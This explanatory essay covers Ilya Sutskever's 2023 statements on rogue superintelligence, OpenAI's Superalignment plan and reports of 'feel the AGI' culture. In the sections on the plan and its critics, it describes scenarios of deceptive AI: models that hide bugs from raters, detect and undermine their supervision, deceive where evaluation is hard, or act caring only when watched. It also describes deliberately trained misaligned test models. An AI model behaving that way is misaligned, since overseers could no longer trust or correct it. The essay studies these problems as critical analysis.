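# Ilya Sutskever on rogue superintelligence and "feel the AGI", July to November 2023

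## The Superalignment announcement of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. In July 2023 he announced that his main research would now focus on keeping a superintelligent AI from going rogue, meaning acting against human intent in ways people cannot correct. He explained this concern in interviews and talks over the following months, and in November he voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reporters later described a company culture in which he urged colleagues to "feel the AGI".

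Sutskever earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success turned much of the field towards large neural networks. He left Google at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI. By 2023 OpenAI had an unusual structure, in which a nonprofit board that included Sutskever governed a company with capped investor profits. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made OpenAI famous.

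Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend, or act on values that are good for them. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the model to give answers that the second network scores highly.

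In February 2022 Sutskever tweeted that the large neural networks of the time might be "slightly conscious", which started a long argument. In May 2023 he, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and they proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also wrote that how to make a superintelligence safe was an open research question, which Sutskever took up six weeks later.

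### The argument and the plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, lists two authors, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. It is therefore a written statement of Sutskever's position, but a joint one, and an outsider cannot tell which sentences are his.

They wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive this decade, and that its power could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction. In a footnote, they explained that they focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast the technology would move, so they chose the harder target. They admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer such a system or prevent it from going rogue. RLHF would not work, because it depends on people judging what the AI has done, and people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are.

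Leike explained this a few weeks later to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most of what ChatGPT did in 2023 was simple enough for a person to tell a good answer from a bad one. Raters can't do that when a model writes an entire codebase. RLHF also teaches a model to avoid the mistakes its raters catch. "Don't write bugs" and "don't write bugs that humans find" fit the same training data equally well, and a model that has learned the second rule looks exactly like one that has learned the first while anyone is checking.

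They planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute (processing power), and use its work to align its successors, step by step, up to superintelligence. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike told Daniel Filan that he expected AI to take over research task by task. By his arithmetic, if AI did 99% of the tasks, the same human staff could support about 100 times the output, and at 99.9% about 1,000 times. He also said that his team's job was to make such a model trustworthy once it existed, and that plenty of other people were already working on making models smart enough.

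The plan had three parts. The first was a training signal for work that people cannot grade unaided. One source was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI. Suppose a model writes a long program with a bug in it. A person may never find the bug, but if a second model flags a line and describes the error, the person can usually check that critique. In a 2022 experiment by Leike's group, people who saw critiques written by a GPT-3.5 model found 50% more flaws in summaries.

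Leike also had a way to measure the weak point. Researchers would plant flaws in some samples, train a copy of the model to tell flawed samples from clean ones, and then have the same base model write critiques. If the trained copy detected flaws that the critiques left out, the model contained information that the overseers were not getting. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap, and a large one would worry him.

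The other source of a training signal was generalization. People can supervise only the easy cases, so it matters how a model trained on those behaves on the hard ones. The team was already splitting existing datasets into easy questions, which a small model got right, and hard questions, which it got wrong, then training a large model on only the easy questions and measuring how well it did on the hard ones.

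The second step was validation, which meant automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internals. The most prominent example was a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 then tried to predict from each explanation alone when the neuron would fire on new text, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched. Leike admitted to Wiblin that the explanations were on average not very good, though one correctly identified a neuron that responds to Canada. He wanted to keep such tools out of training, because a model trained against a lie detector will probably just learn to get past it.

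The third part of the plan was a stress test, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its own methods caught them. To avoid creating a dangerous model, the team would give it a harmless secret goal, such as running a Python command that does nothing. Leike compared this to paying someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

### The deadline and the small print

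OpenAI set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant by mid-2027. Working back from that date, Leike told Filan that the team should have a good idea by mid-2025 of which techniques would align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished the researcher by mid-2026, provided that capable enough models existed. The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would ever pass a hundred.

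Much of the announcement's caution is in its other two footnotes. In one, Leike and Sutskever conceded that, besides human supervision failing, models might stop generalizing well in use or become able to detect and undermine their supervision during training. This is a larger admission than anything about RLHF in the main text, because a model that recognises its supervision could defeat the new methods as well as RLHF.

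According to the last footnote, solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities that it has been solved. If the team did not reach very high confidence in its solution, OpenAI hoped the findings would at least let the company and everyone else plan appropriately.

They did not promise to stop building more capable systems in that case. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public. He told Wiblin that if capabilities had run ahead of alignment, that would be the time to get all the AGI labs together and argue for slowing down.

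### The compute promise

The sentence that drew the most attention promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN 14*, described a team armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute, and Wiblin introduced Leike with "over 20%" of the company's computational resources. But "secured to date" covers only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in a long critique, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), that this differs from 20% of future compute. One reader in the LessWrong comments on that critique was still "pretty sure" that it meant a fifth of everything OpenAI would have over the four years, unless the company ended up with more than it then projected.

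Leike told both interviewers that the phrase covered all the compute OpenAI had available at the time, plus what it had on order. Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as OpenAI acquired more, and Leike said it would depend on how things went.

Hypothetically, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge would then be 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. Those 20 units would be 10% of the company's compute once its total reached 200 units, and 2% once it reached 1,000. At 1,000 units, a pledge of a fifth of the company's total compute would be 200 units.

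One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was raising its spending on capabilities faster than its spending on alignment. Leike answered that the right comparison was with other spending on alignment, and that by this measure the pledge was enormous. He had written on Twitter that it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the listener's question. The July wording would allow alignment to get a smaller share of the company's compute every year.

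Leike said the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that other groups at OpenAI might spend much of it scaling up methods his team had developed. So the promise did not entitle the Superalignment team to any fixed amount. This mattered in May 2024, when the team broke up and Leike said publicly that it had been struggling for compute.

### Does the plan leave the hard part as hard as before?

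Mowshowitz gave the announcement's statement of the problem an A+, but his reaction to the plan was "Oh no". He argued that a human-level alignment researcher is an AGI or very nearly one, and could do capabilities research just as well. OpenAI would therefore have to align a dangerous system before getting any help from it, and at every later step a less intelligent overseer would again have to control a more intelligent system. He compared using A to align B, B to align C and C to align D to a game of telephone, in which small flaws pass down the line and grow. He also distrusted the stress tests, since the misalignment to worry about is the kind nobody thought to train for. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, made a similar point to Reuters, saying that alignment has to be solved before human-level intelligence is built, or by default people won't control it.

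Leike's main reply was that people only need to align the next model, "GPT-N+1". He told Wiblin that he had no idea how to align a vastly smarter system, and that perhaps no living human could work it out. But if people can align the next model, he argued, then so can an aligned AI as capable as those people, and it can go on to align the model after that.

A long comment under Mowshowitz's post, evidently by Leike since the writer retracts one of Leike's tweets as "my original statement", gives more detail. He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Nobody writes a modern compiler in machine code. Programmers write a minimal one and use it to compile the next, which is not circular. On the game of telephone, he said that if B only proposes a technique and humans then decide to use it on C, humans are still aligning C.

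This deals with part of the objection, since the plan is not circular and does not require anyone in 2023 to understand superintelligence. Leike also had a fair point that if the smartest humans cannot solve the problem, no other human-led plan will succeed either. Leahy called it sensible to separate aligning a human-level system from aligning a superintelligence, but he still asked how OpenAI would make sure that the system was human-level and no more. Leike's answer in the comment was that models had been moving through the human range fairly slowly, better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there should be a period in which they are useful without being overwhelming. In mid-2023, that was a forecast based on a few years of language models.

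But if humans are still doing the aligning, as the answer to the game of telephone problem assumes, they must be able to tell a good technique from a bad one, even when the system proposing it would gain from their getting it wrong. The answer therefore depends on Leike's claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it.

Leike argued by analogy that evaluation is easier than generation. It is easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, spectators who could never win a chess game can see who won, and many computer science problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Mowshowitz replied that the computer science problems come with an exact specification and an answer that either works or fails, and that judging a chess position mid-game takes nearly the same skill as playing. In a comment, Leike conceded the point about mid-game positions but maintained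 his point about final results. But an alignment proposal for a future superintelligence is much more like a mid-game position, because people have to decide whether to use it before they can see the final result.

Peer review, another of Leike's examples, supports both sides of the argument. In an earlier essay he had cited a figure that reviewers agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. If two reviewers disagree on 23 papers in 100, at least 23 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, or about one in nine (Mowshowitz put it at one in eight). Most of those papers are honest, whereas Mowshowitz's sharpest point was about deception. If evaluation is easy 99% of the time and hard the other 1%, he argued, a deceptive system will deceive in the 1%.

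Leike acknowledged this, telling Wiblin that humans "aren't that good at evaluating" scientific research and that fake results had sometimes survived for decades. Filan asked him whether the critique method might make people and their AI assistants steadily better at finding critiques that merely sound good. Leike called that a valid concern and one of the key things to figure out. He proposed measuring it with planted flaws and deliberately deceptive models. When Filan pressed him on whether a planted flaw provides "ground truth", Leike withdrew that phrase.

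The tests he proposed are good, but most had not been done in July 2023. They can show that oversight catches the deceptions researchers know how to build, in models about as capable as the researchers, but not that it will keep working on more capable models. Some people still thought the danger was overstated. A LessWrong commenter argued that a misaligned model of merely human ability would struggle to lie consistently or coordinate its lies across many copies, so its overseers could still get honest work out of it and use that work to restore any lost alignment. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from perhaps 60% a year earlier. On the narrower question of success within four years, a play-money prediction market that Filan mentioned was at 15%.

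Three years later the assumption was still unresolved. According to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier proposed debate between AI systems as a method of oversight, thought that AI companies' alignment plans might work but that compelling evidence was lacking for the step from human-level AI to more capable systems.

### How much of the plan was Sutskever's

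Evidence from 2023 suggests that little of the Superalignment plan was new. Leike told Filan that OpenAI's alignment team had previously had two halves. One aligned the company's current models, and that work had since spread to many other teams. The other, "scalable alignment", worked on problems that did not exist yet and "basically" became Superalignment. The critique experiments dated from 2022 and the neuron study from earlier in 2023. Leike had also already published the central idea of automating alignment research in an essay titled *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Mowshowitz returned to that essay in July 2023 because, he wrote, the approach hadn't changed much.

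Generalization is a partial exception. Leike originally planned to avoid relying on it by keeping the tasks that people checked as similar as possible to the ones they did not. He told Filan that the generalization effort was recent, that the researcher Collin Burns was leading it, and that Sutskever "has been raising this question a lot as well". He also credited Sutskever with framing the goal as an attempt to "summon" the relevant concepts inside a model so that it would, in Sutskever's phrase, love humanity. This idea does not appear in the announcement, where the stated aim is to get AI systems to follow human intent.

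Sutskever was a co-founder and board member, and his decision to make alignment his core research focus led several people who disliked the plan to take the announcement more seriously than they would have taken another post from the alignment team. One LessWrong commenter had assumed until then that OpenAI's alignment staff were neither respected nor empowered. Mowshowitz remarked that Sutskever was letting the announcement speak for itself. Leike did almost all of the explaining that summer, in threads, comments and hours of interviews.

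## What Sutskever said in interviews and talks

In the few interviews he gave in 2023, Sutskever talked more about what superintelligence would be like and how he wanted it to feel about people than about the Superalignment plan. The interviews and talks came out between July and November, but he gave one before the July announcement, and one film uses footage that is probably years older.

### The MIT Technology Review interview

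The fullest statement of Sutskever's views is his interview with Will Douglas Heaven for MIT Technology Review, published on 26 October 2023. Heaven wrote that the "new priority" of OpenAI's chief scientist was to work out how to stop an artificial superintelligence from going rogue, rather than to build the next GPT or the next DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He added that Sutskever saw this hypothetical technology coming "with the foresight of a true believer". Heaven's opening paragraphs appear in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*.

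Sutskever may not have switched entirely to AI safety. The journalist Karen Hao later reported, in a passage that Slashdot excerpted, that by the summer of 2023 he was spending half his time on safety, after earlier spending most of it on making AI more capable.

Sutskever told Heaven that aligning superintelligence was an "unsolved problem" and that too few core machine learning researchers were working on it. "It's obviously important that any superintelligence anyone builds does not go rogue," he said, a remark also quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023). In the translated interview in Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), he adds that he is doing this work out of self-interest.

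He told Heaven that AGI was a useful reference point rather than a scientific term, meaning the level at which an AI can do any task a person can. Superintelligent systems would go further and "see things that we don't see". According to *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), he thought they could arrive within ten years.

When Heaven asked what superhuman intelligence would look like, Sutskever pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant, and nobody had seen it before. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine that kind of insight across every subject.

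The example raises a problem for the Superalignment plan, which relies on people being able to judge work they could not have produced. Expert commentators misjudged move 37 even though they could see the whole board and knew the rules. They changed their minds because the game went on and AlphaGo won. This fits Mowshowitz's objection about mid-game positions better than Leike's point about final results.

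Sutskever had two reasons for being so sure that machines would get this far. The first was that if a human brain can do something, a large artificial neural network should be able to do something similar. He told Heaven that most of his work followed from taking this idea seriously. The second was the field's track record. In a part of the interview reprinted in AIPressRoom's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, he said that "one doesn't bet against deep learning" because researchers find a way around each obstacle within six months or a year.

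The brain analogy is a reasonable argument that human-level machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they might arrive or how far beyond humans they could go. Sutskever was extrapolating the date from about a decade of progress, and his shorter-range predictions were not always good. He admitted to Heaven, with some embarrassment, that before ChatGPT's release he had not known whether it was any good and had expected people to find it dull.

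Sutskever told Heaven that AGI could make health care a thousand times cheaper and a thousand times better, cure diseases and solve global warming. Heaven was sceptical, and wrote in the article that people can claim whatever they like about something nobody has built yet. He noted that many researchers thought AGI would need another conceptual breakthrough, and that some thought it would never come. He also reported that Abeba Birhane of Mozilla, Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face had ridiculed the Superalignment announcement on Twitter.

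Heaven's objection applies to the dangers as much as to the benefits, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in people believing in both. The objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures such as "a thousand times cheaper", but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because anyone preparing for a technology that doesn't exist yet has to rely on arguments of this kind.

### Consciousness and merging with machines

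Heaven wrote that Sutskever thought ChatGPT "just might be conscious (if you squint)", but Sutskever's own answer was more hesitant. Heaven had asked him about his 2022 tweet that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London had replied to the tweet that a large field of wheat might, in the same sense, be slightly pasta. Sutskever laughed when Heaven raised the tweet, but he had not meant it as a joke. He compared language models to a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical brain that forms from the random motion of particles and exists only for a moment. In his comparison, the brain exists while you talk to the model and disappears when you finish.

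Heaven asked whether Sutskever meant that something is there while the network is running. Sutskever said he wasn't sure, but that the possibility was hard to argue against.

The comparison explains how a model could be conscious only in short bursts, but it gives no reason to think that a model is conscious at all. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so it is hard to rule out in a great many things. His safety argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, because a system could act against people's wishes without experiencing anything.

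In an October 2023 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post as *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, Sutskever recalled that at five or six he was struck, almost disturbed, by the fact that he had conscious experience. He was later drawn to AI partly because he hoped that building an intelligent computer would teach people something about their own consciousness.

At the end of the interview, Sutskever surprised Heaven by asking whether there would still be room for humans in a world with smarter machines, even if people solved the problem of rogue AI. He said that "many people will choose to become part AI" to keep up, though only the most daring would try it at first. Heaven asked whether Sutskever would be one of them, and he answered "maybe" as he got up to leave. Business Today reported this as Sutskever saying he might be among the first.

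Sutskever seems to have meant this closing remark seriously. He had already proposed merging with AI five months earlier, as a possible answer to a particular problem. Heaven also called him "deliberate and methodical" when he talks, in a passage that appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*.

### Three challenges

He did so in a conversation with Sven Strohband of Khosla Ventures, an investment firm that had backed OpenAI. The video came out on 17 July 2023. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a LessWrong post that transcribes the safety portion, dates the recording to 6 July at the earliest, on the assumption that it discusses the Superalignment announcement.

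That date is almost certainly wrong. Sutskever mentions Altman's testimony to Congress and a letter proposing an international organisation, which OpenAI had posted "a few days ago, actually yesterday". The post on governing superintelligence contains such a proposal, and the July announcement does not. Quartz dated that post to 22 May, the week after Altman testified. Sutskever also tells Strohband that the rules are meant for systems vastly more powerful than GPT-4, and the May post would have applied inspections only above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Khosla Ventures lists the conversation among its CEO summit sessions, so he was probably speaking at one around 23 May, six weeks before the announcement.

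Sutskever told Strohband that it was valid to worry about the AI tools of the day, but "that's not where I allocate my concern". He was thinking about systems perhaps a decade away. He said an AGI would be "kind of like a co-worker", whereas a superintelligence would be far more capable, and he named three safety problems that came from that power.

The first was alignment, which he compared to nuclear safety. People who build a reactor want the energy but have to make sure it won't melt down, even in an earthquake or if someone drives a truck into it. The comparison conveys how reliable an AI system would have to be under conditions its builders did not choose. It leaves out that a rogue AI, unlike a reactor, could detect when it is being inspected and behave well until the inspectors leave. A footnote in the July announcement says that a model might learn to detect and undermine its supervision.

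The second challenge would remain even if the first were solved. People have conflicting interests, and if they control superintelligences, "who knows what's going to happen". Sutskever hoped that superintelligence itself would help, since it would understand reality better than people do.

This hope depends on what kind of alignment people achieve. If each superintelligence simply does what its owner wants, it will help its owner in a conflict. It could mediate fairly only if it also cared about the people on the other side. The LessWrong post draws a similar conclusion, that Sutskever was not trying to make superintelligence alignable to arbitrary goals and that he expected humans and AIs to work out the goals together. Sutskever doesn't say this outright, but it is a plausible reading. The post also notes that his emphasis differed from that of OpenAI's official Superalignment documents.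 Given the likely date of the recording, he already held these broader concerns when he co-wrote the July announcement, which concentrated on the first of the three, so the difference doesn't reflect a later change in his views.

His third challenge was natural selection. He said that things would still change even if alignment were solved, nobody wanted to use superintelligence destructively, and people lived long lives of enormous abundance. He added that selection acts on ideas and organisations as well as organisms. As a hypothetical example, two companies might both run on well-behaved AI, but one stops to consult people before each major decision while the other lets the AI decide. If the second grows faster, then after enough rounds of competition most of the economy may look like it, although nobody chose that outcome and no AI disobeyed anyone.

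Sutskever brought up merging with AI in response to this challenge. He said that "the Neuralink solution of people becoming part AI," a reference to Elon Musk's brain-implant company, might be one way to address the problem, but that he didn't know. Merging might let people compete, but it would not stop the competition. Those who merged more completely could outcompete those who held back, so altered humans would face the same pressure that unaltered humans had. Sutskever spent about a minute on this challenge, and his answer to it was the most tentative of the three.

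### Parents and babies

The goal in the July announcement was AI that follows human intent. In a September 2023 TIME profile, Sutskever described a different relationship, citing the human baby as a precedent for a less intelligent being whose interests a far smarter one protects. "It can be done," he said. "How does this imprinting work?" He said people would eventually be unable to understand AI systems, and by then the imprinting had to be very strong, "so they feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies". In biology, imprinting usually goes the other way, as when a gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. In October, Sutskever told Heaven that a parent's view of a child was the standard he had in mind for the safeguards he hoped to design.

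In a short film that the Guardian released on 2 November 2023, Sutskever said that an AI that people had failed to align would probably not hate them. He said it would treat them the way people treat animals. People have plenty of affection for animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway.

His part of that film is probably several years old. Its director, Tonje Hessen Schei, also made *iHuman*, a 2019 documentary for which Sutskever gave an interview, according to WordDisk's *iHuman (film)*. The newer film mentions ChatGPT only in the news clips around his part, and he says that few people have yet realised how fast AI will advance, which would have been odd to say in late 2023. He also says that natural selection will favour AI systems that put their own survival first, an early form of the third challenge. The film is therefore poor evidence of what he thought in November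 2023, but good evidence that he feared uncaring AI before ChatGPT came out and before he changed how he spent his time in 2023.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also sees this same danger in indifference. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". If he is right, a superintelligence may need something like parental care for people, not just an absence of malice.

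The baby example does show that a much more intelligent being can care for a weaker one, but not how to produce that care. Evolution, not the baby, produced it over millions of years, because parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants. An AI shares no genes with people and has no ancestors whose survival depended on looking after them. Its developers would have to produce the same care through training, and nobody has shown how.

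A defender of the analogy could reply that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can choose what to reward, look inside the network and start again if they dislike the result. If a blind process could produce love for babies, perhaps a deliberate one can produce love for people. That is a fair reply, but the desires evolution gave humans were only loosely tied to what it selected for. It selected humans for leaving descendants, and they invented contraception. Training that rewards caring behaviour could likewise produce a model that cares about people, or one that has learned to act caringly when its trainers are looking. Leike described this problem with "don't write bugs that humans find", and care is harder to check for than bugs.

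Parents also neglect or abandon their children fairly often, and the species survives because there are so many other parents. If there were only one superintelligence, or many copies of one, a failure to care about people would not be offset in this way.

Even if the imprinting worked perfectly, it would not produce an AI that follows human intent, because loving parents overrule their baby when, for example, it wants to play with scissors. A superintelligence that follows human intent leaves the final decision with people, who can correct it, but it will also serve whoever controls it, which is Sutskever's second challenge. One that cares for people as a parent does might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also overrule everyone else when it thinks it knows better. If it were slightly wrong about what is good for them, it would have little reason to let them correct it.

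The two aims could be reconciled if the care included respect for people's decisions, which good parents show more of as a child grows up. But unlike children, who eventually manage without their parents, humans would not catch up with a superintelligence unless merging with machines allowed them to. Sutskever did not say in these interviews which aim should take priority when they conflict.

### Why he expected rivals to cooperate

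In his TED talk, Sutskever addressed the problem that even if OpenAI learned to make an AI that cared about people, another company might build one that didn't. He gave the talk on 17 October 2023, according to TED's note in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. TED released the talk in November, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman.

He was less careful with his terms on stage. He used "AGI" for computers that "will become smarter than us", and said that a very powerful AGI might want to go rogue, "being that it is an agent". But he also said that an AGI could work on the next generation of AGI, so the distinction might not matter for long. If it did that work well, the time between a machine like a co-worker and one far beyond any human could be short.

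He told the audience that OpenAI, including himself, was researching how to build AI that would never want to go rogue. He asked what good this would do if the rest of the world did not follow, and answered that people would start to act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". A year earlier, he said, only enthusiasts had thought that computers would become more intelligent than people, but since then millions of people had talked to a computer that seemed to understand them. He argued that each new generation of AI would make its power more obvious, and the people running AI companies would see how much caution was needed. Competitors would then share technical information to make their systems safe, and governments might do the same.

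One of his examples was the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded that July. The other was OpenAI's promise, which had been on its website for five years, to help another company rather than compete with it if AGI was very close and that company was far ahead.

These examples are evidence for quite different kinds of cooperation. Self-interest explains well why a company would share a safety technique, since it gives up little and lowers the chance that a rival's accident will hurt everyone, including itself. A company that abandons its own project to help a rival gives up what it was founded to build, and by October 2023 OpenAI had not yet faced that choice. Sutskever's summary also left out that OpenAI's 2018 charter limits the promise to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", which leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor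 qualifies.

Sutskever knew that belief in AGI's power makes people cautious but also makes them want to build it first. In the older footage that the Guardian used, he warns that teams in an arms race will have less time to make sure their AGI cares deeply for humans, and says it will be important for several countries to build AGI together.

OpenAI's own history is evidence against his prediction. Mollman recounts that Musk was alarmed by the concentration of AI talent at Google and by what he saw as Larry Page's indifference to AI safety, so he urged Sutskever to leave Google and help found OpenAI as a counterweight. Both men took AGI seriously long before most of the industry did, and they responded by starting a competitor. Sutskever could answer that people change their behaviour when they feel AI's power at first hand, and that AI in 2015 was too weak for that. But then his prediction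 could be properly tested only once companies were close to AGI, when there might be little time left to try anything else.

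## "Feel the AGI": reports of the culture inside OpenAI

Sutskever had been trying to make his colleagues feel AI's power well before he told the TED audience that feeling it would make people cautious. The public found out on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman, when Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic. They had spoken to ten current and former employees on condition of anonymity. Three who had worked with Sutskever said he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. His constant refrain was "feel the AGI", which Hao and Warzel explained as referring to the idea that OpenAI was close to its ultimate goal.

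The article came out during a fight over who would run OpenAI, when anyone who wanted Sutskever to look unfit had a reason to talk about his odder habits. But Hao had started collecting material earlier. Willison noted in a blog post, which shares the article's title, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, that the article drew on her research for a book.

### The chant

According to Hao and Warzel, Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI! Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences, a museum in San Francisco, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Employees liked the phrase enough to make a "feel the AGI" emoji for Slack. Hao and Warzel did not say how many of their sources described the chant, but many people would have witnessed it, and OpenAI could easily have contradicted a false story.

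Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, has since described something similar. He said that in the early days Sutskever would get up on tables to give impassioned speeches, usually about the science-fiction-like future that was coming. His account appears in techyes' *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches*, which copies a news item from coverage of Musk's legal fight with Altman. If Achiam is right, Sutskever was giving these speeches years before OpenAI had a famous product.

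Sutskever used the phrase himself in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He said that in practice "it's very hard to feel the AGI", and compared it to imagining being old and frail. People can discuss old age, but then they go back to a life in which they aren't old. Similarly, he said earlier in the interview that most people experience AI investment only as a dollar figure in the news, and that it was "not really felt in any other way so far".

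This differs a little from the explanation in The Atlantic, where Hao and Warzel took the phrase to be about how close AGI was. In 2025 Sutskever was talking about a failure of imagination, in which someone accepts that AGI will be enormously powerful but carries on as if it won't be. He may not have meant exactly that in 2022, but it would explain why he thought colleagues who had all heard the argument needed a chant as well.

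### The effigy

Hao and Warzel also reported that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist for a leadership retreat. The effigy represented an "unaligned" AI, and he set it on fire to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. They attributed this to two people familiar with the event, who may not have been there.

The article, written in November 2023, placed the offsite "this year", but Hao's book, *Empire of AI* (2025), places the burning in September 2022, at Tenaya Lodge, a hotel near Yosemite National Park. One of the dates could be a mistake, or Sutskever could have burned an effigy twice. At least one summary of the book says he did so at two separate retreats.

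If the book's date is right, Sutskever burned the effigy before ChatGPT came out and about ten months before the Superalignment announcement. That would mean he was dramatising the danger of a rogue AI while, by Hao's account, still spending most of his time making AI more capable.

The book also gives a different meaning to the effigy he burned. It stood for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be aligned, until it turned out to be deceitful, and OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. That danger is much more specific than an "unaligned" AI, and close to the one in the July 2023 footnote about models that undermine their supervision. The duty to destroy the AGI also implies a stronger commitment than anything in the announcement, which did not even promise a pause if alignment fell behind. But the ceremony leaves out the hardest step, which is finding out that the AGI is deceitful.

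### The bunker

The Atlantic first published the bunker story in May 2025 in an excerpt from the book, and Slashdot quoted the excerpt at length. In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was meeting with a group of new researchers at OpenAI when he began, "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He explained that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the core scientists would need protection. He added that getting into the bunker would be optional.

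Hao's account of this conversation comes from one researcher who was in the room. Two other people told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, which supports the idea that he talked this way but not the wording of this exchange. Some retellings overstated the evidence. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, wrote that the two others had been present for the exchange, and that Sutskever spoke "matter-of-factly". The excerpt doesn't describe his tone, which would help to settle whether he was joking.

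Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, reported that neither OpenAI nor Sutskever had responded to Fortune's request for comment. Fortune made the request outside normal working hours, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

The word "doomsday" in that headline is also misleading. In Hao's account, Sutskever wanted to protect the scientists from governments, and a bunker would be little use against a superintelligence that had already gone rogue. The idea resembles the secrecy around the Manhattan Project more than preparation for the end of the world. It is in some tension with the cooperation he predicted in his TED talk a few months later. He could have expected cooperation and still prepared for it to fail, but he told the audience only about the first.

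The most quoted line about Sutskever's beliefs comes from the same researcher, who said that Sutskever was one of a group who thought that "building AGI will bring about a rapture", and that they meant it literally. In some Christian traditions, the rapture is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. The word is the researcher's, and the excerpt does not report Sutskever using it. Hao had two sources, Hinton and an unnamed person, for the milder claim that Sutskever thought AGI was imminent.

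### How far to trust the book

*Empire of AI* draws on many more interviews than the 2023 article, including interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not take part. Shortly before publication, Altman posted that the company had cooperated with only two books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. The additional interviews make Hao's general picture of the company more reliable, but they do little to support an anecdote from only one or two sources.

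*Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* (Bellan, 2025), a TechCrunch interview, presents Hao's thesis that AGI is the ideology of an empire, as Christianity was for European colonial powers, with OpenAI as its "chief evangelist". A writer who holds this view will naturally give space to chants and burnings. That is no reason to think she got them wrong, but a reader should separate what her sources saw from the religious vocabulary around it. Some of that vocabulary, including the word "rapture", came from the sources.

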